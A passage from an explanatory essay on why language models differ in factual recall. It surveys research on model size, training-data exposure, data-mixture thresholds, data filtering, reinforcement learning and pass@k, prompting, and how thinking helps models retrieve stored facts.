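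Some tiny models have among the lowest hallucination rates. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion weights, has the third lowest, at 8%. A small model can learn to abstain without storing many facts, so a low hallucination rate is weak evidence of how much a model knows.

The link between size and accuracy suggests that models of different sizes will differ on recall even when their general capability is similar. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion weights, or about 63 times as many. Better training can evidently make up for a smaller size on many benchmarks, but it would be surprising if it fully did so on obscure facts, since each fact has to be stored somewhere.

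Artificial Analysis has also inferred size from accuracy, suggesting that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models because its accuracy is high. This guess is reasonable but uncertain, because developers often train larger models on more text and release them later. An accuracy gap between two deployed models could therefore come from their size, from exposure to more of the relevant facts, or from both.

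## Training experiments: data mixture, memorization and chance

Researchers who train their own models can separate the effects of model size and data exposure by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can also count how often a fact appears in the training data, or remove it and see what the model loses.

### Counting documents, then deleting them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

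That is a rise of 1.3 logits for a thousandfold increase in documents, or 0.13 logits per doubling. At this rate, doubling the number of documents would raise a score from 50% to only 53%. To match Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol on the conference reviews, a developer would need several hundred times as many documents. The true slope is probably steeper, because counting errors flatten a trend. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one counted document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

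It matters that the subject and the answer appear together. Among questions where they appeared together fewer than five times, accuracy had no correlation with the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer. Something similar may hold for author identification, since a thousand articles about a novelist would do little to teach a model how the novelist writes.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the necessary background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

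Changing the training data is a stronger test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They grouped questions by number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so the deletion could not lower accuracy much there.

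The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so some of the drop may reflect less training overall. A comparison with questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much. But the second model was only slightly worse in general, so less training probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Exposure can explain gaps between deployed models only if developers' data differ enough, and for well-known facts they may not. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts in five collections, including Wikipedia and several large samples of the web, and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If the correlation is 0.95 and the counts have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, a question's count in one collection will typically differ by a factor of about two from the count predicted from another. At 0.13 logits per doubling, that difference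 has little effect.

Trivia questions mostly concern things that appear in hundreds or thousands of documents, though. We can infer little from the correlations about a paywalled newspaper archive that only one developer has licensed, where large differences in exposure are more likely.

Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million weights. By extending a similar trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks far too high, since Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions on AA-Omniscience and surely has far fewer weights. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, finds that failures on rare facts persist even though larger models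 do better on average.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could not work them out by reasoning. A birth city chosen from 200 carries 7.6 bits of information, and all of one person's details come to about 48 bits.

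Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times. These exposures could be in different wordings, so a single pass through the web might contain a thousand exposures to a famous fact.

Low-quality data made a much bigger difference. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less about the people in the remaining eighth, even though each fact still came up 100 times. Putting a label at the start of every useful document, much like leaving "wikipedia.org" at the top of a page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. For a model with 100 million weights, these rates work out roughly as follows:

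| Training text | Exposures per fact | Bits per weight | People stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 | 4 million |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 | 2 million |
| One-eighth biographies, the rest junk | 100 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| The same, with labels on the biographies | 100 | 0.5 | 1 million |

Two developers with identical documents could therefore get very different recall of rare facts if one kept the source's name on each page and the other removed it as clutter. The difference shrinks when facts are repeated more often. With 1,000 exposures in the same junk-heavy mixture, models stored only 1.3 times less than with 100 exposures and no junk.

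A model's design can also affect its recall of rare facts more than common ones. Allen-Zhu and Li compared an older design, GPT-2, with the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs. All three stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but after 100 exposures the newer designs stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2. The cause was a type of layer in the newer designs that other research had found to improve benchmark scores by about 1%. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a 1.3-fold difference in capacity can mean 90% accuracy instead of 70%, a gap of 1.35 logits. So a design choice that slightly improves a model's general score could make it noticeably worse at recalling rare facts.

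Compressing a trained model can have a similar effect. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

Later estimates of capacity are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of 3.6 bits per weight and puts the plausible range at 2 to 4. It estimates the size of closed models from how much knowledge they store, much as Artificial Analysis did for Fable 5. This method could overestimate the size of a small model trained on well-labelled data.

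Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Any frontier model should therefore have the capacity to store facts about Marta Lindqvist, the invented canal-boat columnist, but whether it learns them depends on what else is in the training data.

### Thresholds in the data mixture

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in different proportions. They trained models on each mixture and had them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", counting only exact matches as correct.

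A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of its training text, but it recalled 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million weights, trained on fewer biographies, stayed near zero when they made up as much as 25% of the text and improved steadily only above 30%. When Gu and colleagues fixed the share of biographies and made the models larger, recall also stayed near zero up to a certain size, then climbed quickly to over 60%.

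Training for longer barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 16 times as much text, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost none of them. It should have had ample capacity, since it could store 140 million bits at 2 bits per weight and the 320,000 biographies contained perhaps 15 million.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments without web text, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model's capacity for knowledge. The same number can evidently be useless in a different mixture. So even someone who could search a developer's training data for a name would need to know what else the data contained to judge whether the model had learned it.

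Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by where limited capacity is most useful. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how improbable the model rated the tokens that really came next. Capacity that holds birthplaces cannot also hold the grammar, phrases and common facts that help to predict web text. In an ideally trained model, the biographies earn a place only if

r · p > (1 − r) · v

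where r is the biographies' share of the mixture, p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies, and v is how much one more bit of capacity would lower the loss on web text. If every fact has the same p, all of them cross the threshold together, so recall jumps instead of rising gradually.

As an example, suppose that a set of biographies contains 100,000 facts that take 10 bits each to store, or a million bits in total. One token in ten is the answer to one of these facts. A model that has stored them all saves 10 bits of loss on each such token, which averages out to 1 bit per token of biography. If the same million bits of capacity went to web text instead, they would save 0.01 bits per token of web text. Two developers train models of the same size on slightly different mixtures:

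| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biographies | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Loss saved per 1,000 tokens by storing the facts | 8.0 bits | 12.0 bits |
| Loss saved per 1,000 tokens by improving on web text | 9.9 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Best use of the capacity | web text | facts |
| Facts recalled | none | all |

The threshold is at a share of about 1%. The mixtures differ by only one token in 250, yet B's model recalls every fact and A's recalls none. B's mixture raises its model's loss on web text by 0.01 bits per token. If the model's total loss on that text is about 3 bits per token, the increase is a third of 1%, which would not show up on most benchmarks.

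Larger models have lower thresholds because an extra million bits of capacity reduces their loss on web text by less. Gu and colleagues measured how quickly this loss falls with model size. At that rate, doubling the capacity in this example would lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.4%. Both developers' models would then learn the facts, so a difference in mixture that matters a great deal at one model size can have no effect at another.

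The explanation also predicts that discarding data can improve recall. If biographies keep the same share of the training data but cover fewer people, each person comes up more often. Gu and colleagues tested this on a model with 410 million weights that had recalled almost nothing from the biographies of 1.28 million people. When they kept only a quarter of the people, the model recalled 24% of the facts in the original set, which is nearly everything about the people who remained. Keeping 56% of the people raised recall to 40%, but keeping 62.5% dropped it to almost zero.

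Shorter documents help for the same reason. Gu and colleagues also used real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added one-line summaries giving each person's name, birth date and occupation. With the overall share of biographies still at 10%, the model learned up to 20 times as many facts. So a model trained on a compact directory of journalists could recall facts about them better than one trained on far more text about journalism.

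Thresholds apply to skills as well as facts. When Gu and colleagues replaced part of a mathematics collection with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line, models learned the method only if they were large enough and the examples made up a large enough share of the mixture. This suggests that a model could fail to learn a simple skill because its developer included slightly too few examples, although it might also learn the skill from related material.

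### Removing one field

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from the training data would keep a model ignorant of it. They listed 6,178 technical terms related to biological threats and discarded every pretraining document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the total. They then trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

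| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related questions, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Biothreat-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing gives about 25% on both biology tests. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the unfiltered model knew about 15% of the answers on the first test and the filtered model knew none. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model knew 24% and the filtered model 14%. The filtered model may have done better there because it could rule out some options by comparing them. Two models that would tie on a general index therefore differed clearly in one field because of their training data.

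The half-point difference in the general average means little. With a gentler filter in the last part of training, the average rose to 57.9%, mostly because the score on one reading test rose from 47% to 54%. The average can also stay about the same when scores on individual tests change considerably.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering had kept the knowledge out of their models. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models were slow to learn it. Models that had learned the material and were then post-trained to suppress it recovered it much more easily. The filtered models thus resemble Alder, which never learned the columnist's name. They still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could use facts they had not learned in training.

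Filtering training data removes some things more reliably than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness does not depend on particular ones. An author's name is precise knowledge, so we expect author identification to depend on whether particular documents are in the training data.

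Moonshot removed a different subject from a far larger model, with a smaller effect. The Kimi launch post describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training reinforces what works.

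Moonshot then removed this material and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Moonshot's test, a model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

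| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. The increase is 0.8 logits, which would be a noticeable gap between two models that tie on a general index. But the released model still beats Kimi K3 by 2.1 logits. Most of that improvement came without the security material, so it probably came from general coding training.

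Epoch AI's "deep" explanation of general ability predicts that a skill can improve even when the developer has tried not to teach it, as happened here. This result supports the explanation only modestly, because exploiting software is so close to ordinary programming. The same training might not improve a skill further from code at all, such as recognising a columnist.

The removal was also incomplete. By Maier's account, it covered only mid-training and reinforcement learning, so K3 presumably still learned a good deal about security during its original pretraining. Better general skills may have helped it use that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, in contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

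The tests also differ. Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, much like the biology questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well on those questions too. A hacking test that required models to recall obscure flaws might have shown a larger drop. Because the two experiments also used models of very different sizes, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Still, the results suggest that removing data does more lasting damage to skills that depend on particular facts than to skills a model can piece together from related ones.

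### Same data, different seeds

Two models trained on the same data can end up with different skills. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training documents. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained large groups of models that differed only in their seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that usually got the sums right and a group that usually got them wrong, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have mistaken this gradual rise for a sudden leap in ability.

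Another experiment trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Testing on new sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Among 80 of the larger models, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

The third experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model with half a billion weights. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers to random values 80 times and continued training each resulting model on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored 25% or more. At 5%, most models failed to learn the format, and above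 20%, all of them learned it. A model three times as large learned it consistently at 10%.

The models' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, even though their scores on the questions split into groups. This is an experimental version of the puzzle about deployed models. But the skill tested was following a format, which normal post-training would teach any assistant.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for gaps in skills that consist of many separate facts. Suppose 1,000 conference reviewers are close enough to the threshold that a model has a 50% chance of learning to recognise each one. Two training runs on the same data would learn different people, but each would learn about 500, and their totals would rarely differ by more than 45. Chance could therefore explain why one model recognises a particular writer and another does not. It could hardly explain Opus 5.5's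 lead of 26 percentage points over GPT-6.1 Sol on thousands of reviews, unless it affected something that all the cases share, such as how well a model links writing styles to names.

### From small models to frontier models

Apart from Moonshot's, all these experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier models, and many used invented people or artificial tasks. Sharp thresholds might occur only in small models that have to fit thousands of nearly identical biographies into limited capacity. In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, biographies made up at least 10% of the text, whereas all of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training data of OLMo 2, an open model.

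Larger models seem to lower the threshold without removing it. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They also tested how well three families of released models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, recalled real facts, using Wikipedia page views to estimate each fact's popularity. In each family, the popularity a fact needed for reliable recall fell steadily with model size, much as the theory predicts.

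In the theory, the threshold frequency is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 1.28. The experiments with invented biographies gave an exponent of 1.15. If this trend continued to frontier scale, a model with 1,000 times as many weights could learn facts about 3,000 to 7,000 times rarer. That is a long extrapolation, but the direction is plausible. Frontier models would then all know where Dante was born, but would differ in what they know about minor columnists and forum users.

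The sharpness of the thresholds is less likely to carry over to real collections. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these mix facts of differing difficulty, so a collection as a whole may show no obvious jump even if each fact has its own threshold. This would also help explain why BLOOM's accuracy rose so gently with the number of documents.

In most subjects, a small change in the mixture would then add or remove only a few facts. A large gap between models would need either a big difference in exposure or many facts of similar frequency that cross the threshold together. A forum's regular users could be such a group, because they write in the same place, in similar amounts and with their usernames in the same format. If one developer gave that forum slightly more weight, its model might learn to recognise many of these users at once.

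## Post-training and elicitation: knowledge a model has but does not show

Two models can learn the same facts during pretraining and still score differently, because a test measures only what a model expresses. Post-training shapes what a model expresses by default, and a tester's prompts and settings shape it further. A better prompt may close this kind of gap, but no prompt will close a gap in what the two models learned.

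### How later training changes a skill

Training to abstain can hide knowledge that a model holds only weakly. Suppose two models have the same best guess about who wrote each of 100 texts. For 40 texts the guess has a 90% chance of being right, and for the other 60 it has a 40% chance. If one model is trained always to guess, it will get about 60 right. If the other is trained to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, it will answer only the first 40 and get about 36 right. The gap in accuracy is nearly a full logit, although the two models have the same knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on AA-Omniscience probably understates its knowledge for this reason.

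When a model has been trained to decline, as in Cedar's case, its refusals depend more on the subject of the request than on its confidence. Refusals can also vary with the software around the model, as they did when Claude Fable 5.2 ran inside Claude Code. They may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 seemed worse than 4.7 at naming authors.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answers. Researchers call this form reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It doesn't directly improve a skill that earns no reward, and the habits it builds may not suit other tasks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions. The models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think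 step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved recall. If one developer includes such questions in post-training and another doesn't, their models could differ on recall even if pretraining taught them the same facts.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The student can learn only what those outputs contain. A million worked solutions to mathematics problems might bring it close to its teacher in reasoning but teach it nothing about newspaper columnists. We would expect such a student to do better on an index full of reasoning tests than on questions about obscure facts, although the distillation results below cover only reasoning.

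Calderon and colleagues point to research suggesting that knowledge added in post-training can interfere with a model's use of what it learned in pretraining.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do, is a disputed question. The main evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

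pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Afterwards, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 attempt | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| After, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Before, 100 attempts | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| After, 100 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

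Training nearly tripled the average score on one attempt. But the untrained model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts, because it still has a small chance of solving problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with images, mostly using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on one attempt, while the share of problems the model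 could solve within 256 attempts fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, because a program rarely passes every test by accident.

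Distillation, by contrast, apparently taught a model ways of solving problems that it had lacked. After training on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters beat its starting model however many attempts each was given.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved them on 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These were easy problems, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

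Much of the early improvement in that study was in formatting. The grading program accepted an answer only if it appeared inside particular tags. Another small model put its answer there 9% of the time before training and 53% afterwards, and its score under this strict rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Its accuracy changed much less under a rule that ignored the tags. Du and colleagues also raised the untrained model's strict score to 19.2% by amplifying a few patterns in its internal activity, most of them associated with formatting. But after much longer training, accuracy under the rule that ignored formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reinforcement learning eventually improved more than formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves arithmetic by changing a model's final outputs and leaves its internal representations of errors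 largely as they were.

### When training does add something

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. It proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, as judged by another language model, and concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. This conflicts less with the GSM8K check than it seems to, because a model can often be right for bad reasons and still produce one sound solution in a few hundred attempts.

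Developers can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve by training it too long on ones it already solves sometimes. In a common setup, a model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts practically certain. More training on that problem can hardly raise that chance, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, so that it loses rarer approaches that other problems need. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this overtraining. In the paper's experiments, between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% on one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

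They also followed problems that the starting model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some of these became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so fewer were solvable overall. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of a new ability than they seem, because some may only have been very hard. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of producing 256 failures in a row. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts then rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw therefore depends partly on which problems a developer trains on, and for how long.

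Other experiments help explain when reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems it previously could not. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results at 128 attempts per problem only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models improved results at both one attempt and 32. When the models were first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made them more reliable.

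Combining skills seems to be harder. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if the model had already seen examples with two. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found large gains on the mathematical skills that models practised and almost none on problems that needed a new strategy.

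Some loss may also be unavoidable for mathematical reasons. Suppose algebra is the only way to solve three-quarters of the problems on a test and drawing a diagram is the only way to solve the rest. A model that tries each method half the time scores 50%. If training moves it to algebra 90% of the time, its score rises to 70%, but its success on the diagram problems falls from 50% to 10%. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves more generally that if every method is the only solution to some problems, any change that raises the average must make the model worse at something. The loss can disappear if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. The proof also assumes a fixed set of methods, so it doesn't rule out training that creates a new one.

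On balance, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes adds new ones when the training problems are well chosen. That fits how Kimi K3.1 Pro improved at hacking after Moonshot had removed the security tasks. But there is little reason to expect a model to learn to name authors this way unless a developer rewards it for doing so.

Repeated attempts can also help interpret a gap between two models. If one model names a text's author on its first try and the other does so once in 50 tries, both have probably learned something about the author, provided that they give that name less often for other people's texts.

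### Chess and the chat format

Chess is one skill that appeared to vanish in newer models. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying to messages. Carlini (2023) noted in *Playing chess with large language models* that machine learning models previously had to be explicitly designed for games to play chess well. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was not, yet testers put its strength at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player.

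In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that all of them played badly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI described that model's capabilities as similar to those of GPT-3-era models, so it had no general advantage over newer chat models.

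Dynomight considered four explanations. Training to follow instructions might have destroyed the skill in the chat models. The completion model might have been trained on more chess games, or its architecture might have suited chess better. Other kinds of data might have crowded out chess in the other models' training.

A week later, Dynomight had a partial answer, which Willison (2024) summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. The main problem was the format. A completion model can continue the record of a game, but a chat model receives the moves inside a conversation, and it played much worse as a result. After a lot of work on the prompts, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the old completion model. Most of GPT-4o's deficit was therefore a failure to show skill it already had, though someone who saw only the first round of tests could reasonably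 have concluded that it had never learned to play.

Data probably mattered too. OpenAI researchers had reported that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800. Better prompts would presumably have done much less for a model that had seen few good games. The results are two years old and are weak evidence of how well current models play.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

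The chess tests showed how GPT-4o played with each prompt, but they could not directly measure what it had learned. Calderon and colleagues came closer to this kind of measurement by taking 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and applying their distinction between storing a fact and knowing it.

One of the facts is that the Scottish band Love and Money formed with a bassist named Bobby Paterson. The test of whether a model has stored this fact has two versions. In one, the model sees the article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name, and has to finish the sentence. In the other, it sees the same passage with a question added. The model passes if it is right more than half the time in either version. It has to answer without thinking first, so that it can't easily work out the name from other facts.

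To test recall, they remove the passage. They ask who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, using two wordings for each. The model must pass all four questions. They put every question to 13 models eight times, both with and without thinking. The table shows the results for seven of the models, as percentages of the facts:

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
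|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 13.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The small remainder consists of facts that a model had not stored but could answer with thinking, probably by inference.

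GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had stored almost exactly the same share of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalled slightly more of them, 66% against 62%. With thinking, GPT-5 led by 84% to 77%. Which model looks more knowledgeable therefore depends on whether they think before answering. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, while GPT-4.1 was only prompted to.

A model's size mainly affects how many facts it stores. The share of facts not stored falls from 85% in the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. However, the share stored but not recalled rises from 13% to 32%, so the larger model still doesn't recall many of the extra facts it stores.

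Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 85% from the most-viewed pages and 63% from the least-viewed pages. More exposure to a fact may therefore help a model recall it, even after the model has stored it.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for it. A model can evidently recognise a connection that it fails to produce, much as Fable 5.2 named more reviewers once it had a list.

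Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, at least in models trained to think. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. For facts a model had not stored, thinking helped with only 5–20%. Thinking also made these models more consistently correct, so Calderon and colleagues largely rule out the explanation that it only makes answers more varied, and one of them more likely to be right by chance. In the Gemma models, a prompt to reason step by step made correct answers less consistent, so the full benefit may depend on post-training.

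The paper concludes that recall, more than storage, now limits the factual accuracy of frontier models. This is convincing for Wikipedia facts, but the size of the gap between stored and known facts depends partly on the paper's definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four tests to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each of the four, it would count as knowing only about 81% of the facts. The passage in the storage test also gives the model more clues, so a good guess could occasionally be counted as storage.

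Wikipedia is also among the sources developers are most likely to include in training. A model that has stored 98% of Wikipedia's facts may have stored none from a paywalled regional newspaper. Missing data could still be the main problem for the obscure names on which models differ in author identification.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Recalling who played bass in a band doesn't take several steps of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. They asked 2,000 factual questions up to 100 times each.

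Reasoning improved recall in every comparison, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. In the most extreme cases, the share of questions answered correctly at least once nearly doubled. By contrast, when reinforcement learning improves a model at mathematics, the starting model usually catches up after enough attempts. Reasoning doesn't seem to improve recall by breaking complex questions into steps, since questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

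Gekhman and colleagues tested two mechanisms on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that generating more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on one attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates.

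Gemini might simply work better in reasoning mode, so the researchers also tried writing the filler sentence only once. This helped less than repeating it, which means that the length itself mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Filler never matched real reasoning over the full range of attempts, but it came close on a single attempt, where real reasoning scored about 28% and 57% on the two question sets.

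The second mechanism is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

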